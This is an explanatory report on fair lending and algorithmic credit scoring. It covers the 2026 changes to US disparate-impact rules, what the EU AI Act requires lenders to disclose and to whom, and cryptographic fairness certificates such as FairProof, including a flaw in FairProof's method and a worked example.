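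Applicants' protection now depends on the kind of loan and the state. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims because the Supreme Court recognized them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact rule. A woman refused a car loan could bring such a claim only under a state law that allows it, or in a court that rejects the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

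On April 22, 2026, the day the CFPB published its rule, DFS reminded New York lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may still break state law, according to Orrick's *NYDFS reiterates companies' fair lending obligations under state banking laws* (2026). DFS, which had cleared the Apple Card, thus kept a test that federal bank examiners had dropped. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block it, according to Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026). The association says the rule pushes lenders toward decisions that take race into account. The same objection could apply to a search for less discriminatory alternatives, in which a lender chooses between models partly by their effects on Black applicants.

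Participants in the Upstart monitorship are now challenging the federal rule in court. Relman Colfax represents plaintiffs in a case in Washington. In October 2026, two other organizations, represented by LDF and NCLC, filed a second suit in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Because the Upstart findings were published, anyone can still read that Black applicants' approval rates fell below the monitor's threshold and judge the company by the old standard, despite this change of policy. But the monitor's argument for Model 2 depended on what a court would probably require of Upstart. The monitor quoted a sentence that the CFPB has since deleted from Regulation B's official commentary. The sentence said that a practice could be illegal if means that were less disparate in their impact could "reasonably" achieve the lender's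 need "as well".

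## What regulators and the public each see under the EU AI Act

In the United States, an examiner or a settlement usually determines how much of a lender's fairness testing becomes public. In the European Union, the AI Act, adopted in 2024, specifies which documents go to the authorities and which become public. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud (Annex III, point 5(b)). An amendment in July 2026 postponed most of the duties for these tools to December 2027, so lenders are still preparing for many of the rules described here.

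Suppose a software company sells a loan-scoring tool to a bank, which uses it to assess a woman who wants a car loan. Under Article 3 of the Act, the software company is the "provider" and the bank is the "deployer" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up text of the Act). A bank that builds its own tool is both.

### The technical file and its bias tests

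Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under Article 11, it must write a technical file before selling the tool. Annex IV requires the file to include the origin of the training data, the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, the tool's accuracy for specific groups, and signed and dated test reports. The file must cover much more than New York City employers have to publish about their hiring tools.

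The Act does not specify a measure of fairness or an acceptable gap between groups. In the earlier example of 400 loan applicants, a provider could emphasize the equal approval rates among qualified men and women instead of the impact ratio of 0.70. *AI Certification*, by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, summarizes two German studies of how companies and experts approach the problem. Practitioners often asked for clear performance thresholds and hoped future standards would help. European standards bodies are behind schedule, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the duties.

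Testing for racial bias usually requires data on race, which EU privacy law restricts as a "special category" of personal data. The July 2026 amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), adds Article 4a, which sets out when companies may use such data to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. They must not let other parties access the sensitive data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

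These safeguards protect applicants, but they also make the tests harder to repeat. An outside researcher cannot obtain the sensitive data from the company, and an authority that inspects the tool years later may find a signed report but not the data it was based on. Tests that compare men and women face fewer obstacles, because sex is not one of the special categories.

### Who checks the tool

Before selling the tool, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. For a loan-scoring tool, the provider does this itself, without a notified body (an independent organization authorized to assess products). *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets the same procedure for all of points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which also include hiring, education and public benefits.

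Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system follows the Act, that its technical file meets the requirements, and that its design and development process matches the file. Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the first bank uses the tool.

A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, can choose between checking its own system and hiring a notified body if it has fully applied official standards. It must use a notified body if no suitable standards or official specifications exist, or if it has applied a standard only in part. When the police or immigration authorities will use the system, the public authority that supervises it acts as the notified body. Notified bodies also check the AI in some products that already need outside testing,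 such as medical devices.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, an outside body, called a notified body, examines the provider's quality management system and technical file. Fresz and colleagues expect AI certification to rely mainly on examining how companies build their systems. In one of the studies they summarize, 15 experts said that tools for explaining AI models can help find biases but cannot establish that a model is safe to use. A notified body might therefore detect careless testing more easily than an unfair model.

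Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend outside assessment to lending tools, but it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. A provider must repeat its assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes to a learning system that the provider planned and documented at the start. A tool that retrains itself on new loans each month could therefore change considerably without a new assessment.

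### The CE mark and the public database

After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity (Article 47) and adds the CE mark (Article 48), which also appears on toys and phone chargers. For software, the mark can appear in the interface. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. Loan-scoring tools are normally assessed without one, so they would carry the mark alone. Few customers may notice the difference, since participants in the British certification experiment approved of self-declaration about as much as commercial auditing. The woman may not see the mark if only the loan officer uses the interface.

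Article 49 also requires the provider to register the tool in an EU database that anyone can search. *Annex VIII* lists 13 fields, including the tool's name and purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, the countries where it is available, a copy of the declaration, and the instructions for use. None covers the results of bias tests.

The instructions may offer the best clue about the system's fairness. Article 13 requires them to include the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. In the example of 400 applicants, the system made the right decision for 160 of 200 men and 170 of 200 women. The instructions could therefore list 80% accuracy for men and 85% for women but omit the approval rates, which were 50% for men and 35% for women. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures might conclude that the system favored women.

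The database also omits some of the banks that use each tool. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, only public bodies and those acting for them have to register their use of a high-risk system. The woman could look up the software company's tool but not find out there that her bank had bought it. Article 27 requires the bank to assess how the tool may affect people's fundamental rights and to send the results to the authority. A public agency that scores welfare applicants must put a summary of its assessment in the database, but a private bank does not have to.

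Some systems used in sensitive areas are not high-risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. A provider that decides its system qualifies for this exemption must still register it. The European Parliament and Council kept that duty but shortened the entry. The entry still includes the condition the provider relies on, but no longer summarizes the reasons or lists the countries where the system is available. The exemption therefore leaves a public record, unlike in New York City, where employers can decide in private that the hiring law does not cover their tools. A loan-scoring tool cannot use the exemption, because Article 6(3) always treats the profiling of individuals as high-risk.

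### Police and migration systems

Police forces and border agencies register many of their AI systems in a secure, non-public section of the EU database. Article 49(4) requires this for high-risk biometric, law enforcement and migration systems used in policing and border control. Only the Commission and certain national authorities have access to that section.

Those authorities find less in the closed section than the public finds about a lending tool. Providers fill in seven of the 13 fields, and the six they omit include the description of inputs and logic, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. *Annex II*, by the European civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, marks the fields that do not apply to these systems. A police force that uses such a system registers its contact details and a link to the provider's entry, but not the summary of its rights assessment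 that a welfare agency must post. If the provider has declared a system not high-risk, the condition that justified the exemption does not appear in the closed section.

A police face recognition system may therefore get a stricter check before use than a loan-scoring tool, yet not appear in the public database. Secrecy can prevent suspects from learning how to evade a system, but that is a weaker reason to hide the existence of a tool that helps officials assess asylum claims, because applicants cannot avoid the procedure.

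### What the authority can demand and must keep secret

When a bank uses the tool for lending, the authority under Article 74 is normally the national financial supervisor. The supervisor can demand the documentation and, where necessary, the training and test data. It can see the source code only if it makes a reasoned request and other methods of checking the tool have proved insufficient.

Equality bodies, which enforce the laws against discrimination, can also obtain documents. The Omnibus rewrote Article 77 so that they request these from the supervising authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. They keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly.

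Article 78 restricts what these officials can pass on. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, the duty covers trade secrets and source code and also binds notified bodies. The exceptions come from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which allows some disclosures in the public interest. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the rule is meant to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

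The Omnibus requires the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises certain AI systems, to publish its decisions when it finds a violation and to name the company. This duty does not apply to a scoring tool that a bank provides and its financial supervisor oversees, because the AI Office does not supervise that tool.

### What the applicant can ask for

Article 26 requires the bank to tell the woman that it is using a high-risk system. If the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her rights, Article 86 entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. She asks the bank for this explanation, and the bank may have to rely on what the software company has told it.

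The right to explanation in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers some decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so Article 86 may add most when a loan officer makes the final decision using an AI tool's score. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society, argues that the new right may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. BEUC, the European consumer federation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

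Companies cannot withhold their scoring method simply by calling it a trade secret. *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* (2025) concerned a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, report that the EU's Court of Justice rejected blanket claims of secrecy and required an authority or court to weigh each claim. The case arose under the GDPR, but they argue that its logic also applies elsewhere.

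An explanation covers only one decision. The table shows what the Act entitles each party to see, though a company may share more.

| Evidence | Provider | Authority | Outside researcher | Loan applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file, including bias tests (Article 11) | Yes | On request | No | No |
| Training and test data (Article 74) | Yes | Where necessary | No | No |
| Source code (Article 74) | Yes | As a last resort | No | No |
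| Private bank's rights assessment (Article 27) | No, unless the bank shares it | Results, sent by the bank | No | No |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the database | Yes, in the database |
| Declaration of conformity (Article 47) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the database | Yes, in the database |
| CE mark (Article 48) | Yes | Yes | Where displayed | Where displayed |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | No, unless the bank shares it | When investigating | No | Her own, from the bank |

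The public gets the tool's instructions and the provider's declaration that the tool complies, but only the provider and any authority that requests them can see the test results behind that declaration.

### What applies in December 2026

The Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk duties, took effect on July 27, 2026, days before they were due to start. European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The official reason for the delay was that standards and guidance were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

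| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices (Article 5) | In force since February 2025; new bans on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent and on child abuse material apply from December 2, 2026 |
| Permission to use sensitive data in bias tests (Article 4a) | In force |
| Bias tests, technical file, instructions, notice to applicants, rights assessment (Articles 10 to 27) | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
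| Self-assessment, CE mark, registration (Articles 43 to 49) | Not postponed, but they depend on requirements that are |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems |

The last two rows are open to dispute. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. The right to an explanation is in another chapter, but Section 1 contains the rule that makes the tools in Annex III high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that the woman has no right under Article 86 until that rule applies in December 2027. Her rights under the GDPR do not depend on this date.

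Many existing tools may remain exempt for longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act will apply to companies with high-risk systems on the market before the deadline only if they significantly change the design. Under the Omnibus, one earlier sale is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. If the software company sells its tool to one bank in November 2027, it can sell the same design to others in 2029 without a technical file or a CE mark. Lenders update their models often, so how long their systems stay exempt depends largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change, which remains unclear under the Omnibus. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

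### What people want from AI rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They used quotas to match each country's population by age, gender and education. In a conjoint experiment, participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

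Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, roughly 56% to 44%. People also preferred government to company control and international to national rules, but each preference was about a quarter as large. People in four countries, including Germany and the US, preferred government control, while Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies. In the workplace questions, the closest to hiring and lending, people had no clear preference between government control and self-regulation.

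Trust in government did not predict whether people thought AI needed regulation, and neither did political ideology or trust in technology companies. People who saw AI as risky or knew more about it were more supportive. The lack of a link with trust in government may help explain why many Americans want AI regulated but lack confidence in their government's ability to do it. The study did not ask whether people would accept a regulator that kept its evidence confidential. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the EU's approach comes closest to what the public wants, but they base this on safety, public authority and international cooperation, not on disclosure.

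In an earlier German survey, *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (2024), Kimon Kieslich and Marco Lünich asked people directly about their support for bans, audits and public registration of systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. They varied whether the police used the system live or afterward, and whether the purpose was to catch criminals or to protect a public event. Demand for regulation was similar in all four cases. People who expected the systems to discriminate wanted stricter rules, while those who trusted AI or the police more were less likely to want a ban.

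Trust in the police and trust in government are different attitudes, and the two studies asked about different kinds of support. Together, the studies suggest that distrust of an institution matters more when that institution will use the system. The AI Act requires outside assessment of many police biometric systems, but it requires them to be registered in the section that the public cannot see.

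### For and against dividing the evidence

The Act gives each audience the detail it can use. A loan applicant would learn little from source code or a technical file of several hundred pages, while a supervisor can examine both without exposing the company's methods to its rivals. Margoni and King, who focus on the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, describe this as giving sensitive information to narrower audiences and making public the information needed for accountability.

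Even before anyone complains, an EU provider must try to reduce the bias that its tests reveal, unlike an employer in New York City. Under Article 99, companies that break the rules for high-risk systems can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. A provider that signs a false declaration takes a considerable risk if an authority is likely to inspect its file.

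The Act does not guarantee that a regulator will inspect a lending tool. The provider assesses its own system, and the supervisor may never ask for the documentation. Researchers collected and checked New York City's audits, but they could not do the same with a European lender's bias tests because the Act does not require anyone to publish the results.

Companies may also label too much as secret. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), providers who claim ownership over basic features of their systems can undermine the transparency that Articles 13 to 15 require. Margoni and King find a similar weakness in the Commission's template for the public summary of a general-purpose model's training data. The template leaves so many choices to providers that the summaries may offer only formal transparency that nobody can verify.

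One proposal would make public the information people need to enforce their rights, unless the provider proves that it must stay secret. An independent authority would decide, record its reasons and disclose as much as possible, and its decision would be open to review. A company with a loan-scoring tool, for example, would have to justify withholding the tool's approval rates for men and women, which would be difficult because a rival could not rebuild the model from two percentages.

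## Proof without disclosure: FairProof and cryptographic certificates

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check a claim about a bank's secret model without trusting an auditor or a regulator. Yadav and colleagues built FairProof to certify individual fairness this way. Later systems handle larger models or compare groups of applicants.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover, who knows a secret, and a verifier, who does not. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Ben, who is color-blind. She wants to convince him that the colors differ without telling him which ball is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks Ana whether he swapped them. If the colors differ, she always knows. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times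 in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced but still does not know which ball is red.

Cryptographers can prove statements about secret numbers without revealing the numbers. In some proofs the verifier has to question the prover repeatedly, but many modern systems replace those questions with a single file. In FairProof, the bank is the prover and the customer is the verifier. The secret is the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an application into a decision.

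A proof about a secret model is of little use if the bank can pick a different model for each proof, so the bank makes a commitment before it starts lending. It runs the weights through a function that produces a short string and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank cannot feasibly find other weights that match it. Every later proof refers to the string, so a customer can confirm that her proof is about the same weights as everyone else's.

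### How FairProof certifies a decision

FairProof divides the numbers in an application into sensitive features, such as sex, and all the rest. Let *x\** be the customer's application and *f*(*x\**) the decision on it. The model is individually fair for her within a radius ε if, for every possible application *x*:

distance between the nonsensitive features of *x* and *x\** ≤ ε ⇒ *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x\**)

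The certificate is a value of ε for this one customer. Anyone whose other features are within ε of hers gets the same decision, whatever their sex, so a larger value covers more people. The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, measured after Yadav and colleagues rescaled every feature by its standard deviation to put income in dollars and age in years on a comparable scale.

FairProof calculates ε using methods from research on robustness, which measures how far an input can move before a model's decision changes. It sets the customer's sex to male and measures the distance from her finances to the nearest point where the decision would change. It then does the same with her sex set to female and reports the smaller distance as ε. With several sensitive features, it repeats the measurement for every combination of their values.

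Measuring that distance in a neural network requires a search. FairProof works on networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. Each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to a region of possible applications, and within a region the network reduces to a linear formula. The regions have flat sides, some of which lie on the boundary between approval and refusal. The search starts in the region that contains the customer's application, lists the distance to each side and crosses the nearest one into the next region. It repeats these steps until the nearest side left on the list is part of the decision boundary.

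Proving the exact distance to a side would take a lot of computation, so FairProof uses the distance to the infinite flat surface that contains the side. Someone standing past the end of a wall may be five meters from the wall but only three meters from the line it would follow if extended. The substitute distance is never larger than the true one, so using it can only make the certificate more conservative.

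The bank then has to prove that it carried out the search correctly:

- It started in the region that contains the customer's application.
- It calculated each distance correctly.
- Each region it entered shares the side that it crossed.
- It took the sides in order of distance.
- It stopped at the decision boundary and not before.

The bank also proves that ε is no larger than any of the distances it found for the groups, and that the committed weights produce the decision the customer received. Her software checks the proof against the published string, her application, the decision and ε. The proof reveals nothing about the weights except how many sides the search crossed, although the design assumes that the type of network is public.

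Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on three public datasets. On the German credit data, where the sensitive feature was whether the applicant was a foreign worker, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average. The proof was 43.5 KB and took seconds to check. The bank also needed 0.67 minutes of preparation, which it could finish before the customer applied. At 1.17 minutes per certificate, a lender with 100,000 applications a year would need about 81 days of computing on one ordinary processor, a small expense.

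The obstacle is model size. The 1.17 minutes was the fastest time in six tests, all on tiny networks with six or 10 hidden units, and the others took two to five minutes. Each extra unit can double the number of regions, and the bank has to find a point inside every region in advance. The maximum is 1,024 regions with 10 units and more than 10³⁰ with 100.

### A worked example

A model with only two financial features is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a bank gives each applicant the score

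0.6*a* + 0.8*b* + 0.5*g* − 3

and approves anyone whose score is above zero. Here *a* measures income and *b* measures savings, while *g* is 1 for women and 0 for men. A woman applies with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2.5. Her finances contribute 1.8 + 2.0 = 3.8, so she scores 1.3, and a man with the same finances would score 0.8.

The score falls fastest when *a* and *b* fall in the proportion 0.6 to 0.8. Moving one unit in that direction lowers it by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so an approved applicant's distance to refusal equals the score. The two distances are 1.3 and 0.8, and the certificate is the smaller one, 0.8. Any applicant, male or female, whose income and savings are within 0.8 of hers is approved.

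A model with that certificate can still use sex in its decisions. A man with *a* = 2.5 and *b* = 1.8 scores −0.06 and is refused a loan, while a woman with the same finances scores 0.44 and gets one. Both applicants are 0.86 away from this customer, just outside the area her certificate covers.

A small certificate is not evidence of discrimination either. If the bank removes *g* from the formula, an applicant with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1.6 scores 0.08 and gets a certificate of 0.08, only because she is a borderline case. This complicates the evidence that FairProof can tell fair models from unfair ones. Yadav and colleagues produced the "unfair" networks by training them without a safeguard against overfitting, which earlier research had linked to unfairness. These networks had smaller values of ε. But overfitted networks tend to change their decisions abruptly in general, which could explain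 the smaller values without any unequal treatment.

Now suppose the bank changes the weight on *g* from 0.5 to −1.

| Weight on *g* | Score as a man | Score as a woman | Distances to a changed decision | Smallest distance | Largest ε the definition allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8, approved | 1.3, approved | 0.8 and 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0.8, approved | −0.2, refused | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2 | None |

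The bank now refuses the woman and lends to a man with identical finances. No radius can be valid, because even at a distance of zero a person of the other sex gets a different decision. Yet the smallest distance to a different decision is still 0.2, because the woman would have to gain 0.2 before the bank approved her, and the man would have to lose 0.8 before it refused him.

The algorithm that Yadav and colleagues published would issue her a certificate of 0.2. It measures how far each version of the applicant is from the decision boundary but never checks whether they are all on the same side. The paper presents taking the smallest distance as equivalent to its definition of fairness, but this is true only if the applicant's own finances lead to the same decision for every group. The paper's formal security guarantee also requires that a false certificate almost never pass the check.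 The supporting argument covers each step of the search separately, and no step compares the decisions.

The bank already proves the decision for the customer's actual sex. It could fix this flaw by also proving the decision for the other sex and issuing no certificate if the two differ. This should add little computation, because most of the computation goes into checking whether each side lies on the decision boundary. Without this step, a woman whom the bank refused because of her sex could receive a mathematically valid proof of a false claim about fairness.

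### Larger models and live applications

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, could not run FairProof on an image recognition network with 20 units in its hidden layer. Their system, PANDA, uses an existing method that encloses the output of each unit between two straight lines and carries those limits through the network layer by layer, instead of searching through regions. PANDA produced a proof for a network with 2.9 million parameters in about four minutes, and checking it took about 10 seconds. On a small network from FairProof's tests, PANDA created a proof in about half the time FairProof took, but its proof was larger and took longer to check.

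PANDA proves that a model makes a specified decision for every application in an area around a given one. A bank could therefore run it once for each sex, specifying the same decision both times. In the flipped example, the proof of approval would succeed for the man's version and fail for the woman's, so the bank could not hide the difference.

A decision without a PANDA certificate may still be stable, though, because the limits PANDA calculates are sometimes too loose to confirm it. The proofs also apply to a version of the model with rounded numbers. Zhong and colleagues timed a version without the part of the cryptography that hides the weights, and they expect adding it to increase the running time by only a small constant factor.

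FairProof and PANDA certify one application at a time. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead proves a limit on the gap between groups. Its system does this without running any applications through the model, using only the secret weights and population statistics such as the average income of men and women, which the bank could take from census figures. For example, if women average 0.2 lower than men on feature *a* and 0.1 lower on feature *b*, a model that scores people by 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* − 3 will give women an average score that is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20 lower.

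Neural networks are harder to certify because each layer applies a nonlinear function. FairZK therefore calculates how much the gap could grow at each layer, given how steeply each unit's output can change with its input and how far people differ from their group's average. The result is an upper limit on the true gap. Zhang and colleagues generated a proof of such a limit for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The bank would need to generate this proof only once for each version of the model.

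| System | What the bank proves | Largest model tested | Time to create a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | People similar to this customer get the same decision | About 130 parameters | 1 to 5 minutes per customer |
| PANDA | One decision holds for all inputs close to a given one | 2.9 million parameters | 4 to 6 minutes per input |
| FairZK | The gap between two groups' average outputs is below a limit | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds per model |

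The gap in average outputs may differ from the gap in approvals. If every man gets an output of 0.52 and every woman gets 0.48, the averages differ by only 0.04. But a bank that approves everyone above 0.50 would approve all the men and none of the women. The two gaps match only if the bank treats the output as a probability of approval. For example, it would approve 52% of the people who get 0.52.

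Population statistics may also not reflect the people who apply to a particular bank. Another protocol certifies group fairness on live applications. The bank and the applicant each sign a record of the application and the decision, and the applicant sends an auditor a coded fingerprint of the record that reveals nothing about her. This adds about a quarter of a second. Later, the bank proves to the auditor that the gap in approval rates across all recorded applications is below an agreed limit. For a random sample chosen by the auditor, the bank must also prove that the committed model made each decision and that each record matches its fingerprint.

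The random sample makes cheating risky. If the auditor samples 3,800 applications from each group and the bank has falsified enough records to shift the reported gap by one percentage point, the bank's chance of escaping detection is about five in a billion. Zhang and colleagues say this method cuts the number of cases that need a computationally intensive proof from one million to 7,600. They estimate that it would still take about 343,000 seconds, or four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters.

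Applicants contribute evidence to this check, but the auditor receives the verdict, and the guarantee depends on the auditor not colluding with the bank. The protocol also equalizes results by setting a separate cutoff for each group, so two people with identical finances could get different decisions because one is a woman. This would expose an American lender to a claim of disparate treatment. It would also violate FairProof's definition of fairness, and a bank's ability to prove each measure does not resolve that conflict.

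### Choices that a proof does not cover

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, object to how researchers build such systems. Proving a claim about AI by cryptography or statistics first requires turning a complicated governance question into a precise statement. The paper argues that researchers do this with shared, unexamined assumptions, and that the resulting errors leave loopholes for dishonest companies. People may then trust the verification process more than they should. The paper recommends developing nontechnical checks alongside the technical ones.

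FairProof's published calculation omits a comparison, so a bank could prove every step of it and still certify a discriminatory decision. A programmer can add the comparison, but other gaps depend on who makes the choices that come before the proof.

If the bank chooses the fairness measure, it can choose one that its model passes. A model that refused every applicant would pass every test in the table above. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that only a trivial model can be fair on every possible input.

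The bank can also decide which applicants count as similar. FairProof ignores differences in the features the bank lists as sensitive and counts differences in all the others. Suppose a bank drops *g* from its formula and adds *c*, which is 1 for applicants who attended a college with mostly Black students, with a weight of −1. Of two applicants with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2.5, the one with *c* = 0 gets a loan and the one with *c* = 1 is refused. If the bank does not list *c* as sensitive, the two are one unit apart. Their certificates are about 0.57 and 0.14, so neither covers the other applicant, and both are valid. If the bank lists *c* as sensitive, no certificate is valid for either applicant. Cryptography cannot settle whether a feature like *c* should count as sensitive, and the dispute over Upstart's use of education data centered on a similar question.

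FairProof is less vulnerable to selective test data because it works from the model's weights and the customer's own application. A bank cannot improve its certificate by choosing a favorable test set, as a New York employer could do with its audit under the hiring law. Other schemes are still vulnerable. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that many cryptographic certificates are valid only for a fixed audit dataset, not for new data, and they propose stricter security definitions.

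The bank might also prove fairness for only part of its system. A customer needs every input to check a FairProof certificate, so the committed model cannot secretly use a fact about her. But one of those inputs could be a "risk score" from a separate model that does take her sex or race into account, and the proof would not cover how the bank arrived at that score. For very large networks, Yadav and colleagues suggest that a company might verify only the final layers. That would create the same loophole, because the earlier layers could encode a person's race in their output. FairProof also certifies a category such as approval or refusal, so a bank could approve two similar people and use another model to charge one of them more.

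### Is the committed model the one in use?

Commitments are a strong reply to the objection that a company might get one model certified and then use another. Each FairProof certificate includes a proof that the committed weights produced the customer's decision, and the proof would fail if the bank had used different weights. If two customers' proofs match the same published commitment, the same model made both decisions. A conventional audit cannot give either customer that assurance because it looks only at a sample of past decisions. Retraining the model also changes the commitment, so an old certificate could not stay attached to a new model, whereas a seal on a bank's website can stay up after the model changes.

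The reply depends on arrangements outside the proof. Yadav and colleagues assume that the company publishes its commitment before it uses the model, and they leave the implementation to existing methods. If the bank privately sent one commitment string to men and another to women, every proof would still pass. Customers therefore need one public place to compare strings, ideally dated so that anyone can see when the bank changed its model. Someone also has to write the checking software, and a customer who gets it from the bank has to trust the bank again.

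The bank must also supply a proof with every decision, or at least be unable to predict which ones someone will check. FairZK's design would let customers confirm that the certified model made their decisions, but Zhang and colleagues focused on proving the model's fairness and did not develop this step. Proving every decision takes a lot of computation for a large model, so the protocol for live applications checks a random sample.

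### Does a proof change what people do?

Even a sound proof might not affect customers' trust, because participants in the 2024 seal study understood verification less than any other kind of seal. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a mathematical proof affects what people do with money. A robo-advisor is a program that invests on a customer's behalf. The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest.

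Each participant saw one of four advisers. Three were versions of a program called FinBot. One came with no assurance, and one had a certificate from TÜV, a testing organization that Germans know from car inspections. For the third, participants read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly, including that it took clients' risk preferences into account. The fourth adviser was a person with a professional certificate.

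| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Belief that they understood the adviser (1 to 5) | Average invested | Median invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, mathematically proven | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof clearly changed people's trust in FinBot, their mistrust of it, or how dependable they thought it was. The small differences could easily have been due to chance. The proof did make people more confident that they knew how FinBot worked and what its limits were. They had little basis for that confidence, since the description did not explain how the program chose investments.

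Tausch and colleagues note that the median investment was €15,000 higher for the proven FinBot than for the one with no assurance, and suggest that a proof might influence behavior without people noticing, but the evidence for this is thin. The difference in average investment was about €4,300, barely more than one standard error, and none of the tests found a significant effect. Many participants chose round figures such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices could move the median a long way. A study of this size could still have missed a real but modest effect.

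The outcome of the investment mattered far more. The researchers told half the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, and the average dependability rating was 4.91 out of 7 compared with 3.42. Participants had read that market conditions were partly responsible, but they judged the adviser by the result anyway. If loan applicants do the same, a refusal may affect their trust more than any proof of fairness that comes with it.

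The experiment only partly resembles a loan application. The money was imaginary, and the investor, unlike a loan applicant, could decline to rely on the model. Participants read only that a proof existed, so they could not check it. Someone who receives a FairProof file could check it, but she would probably see only a message that the check had succeeded, and she would have to know what that message covered.

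Tausch and colleagues plan another study with money at stake and a fuller explanation of what a proof guarantees. For now, they advise companies to pay for formal verification only when the benefit is clear, and suggest that it may influence professional software buyers more than the public. These buyers could ask which property the company had proved and who had defined it. Few loan applicants would know to ask that, but a consumer organization could ask on their behalf and run the checking software on certificates that applicants send in.
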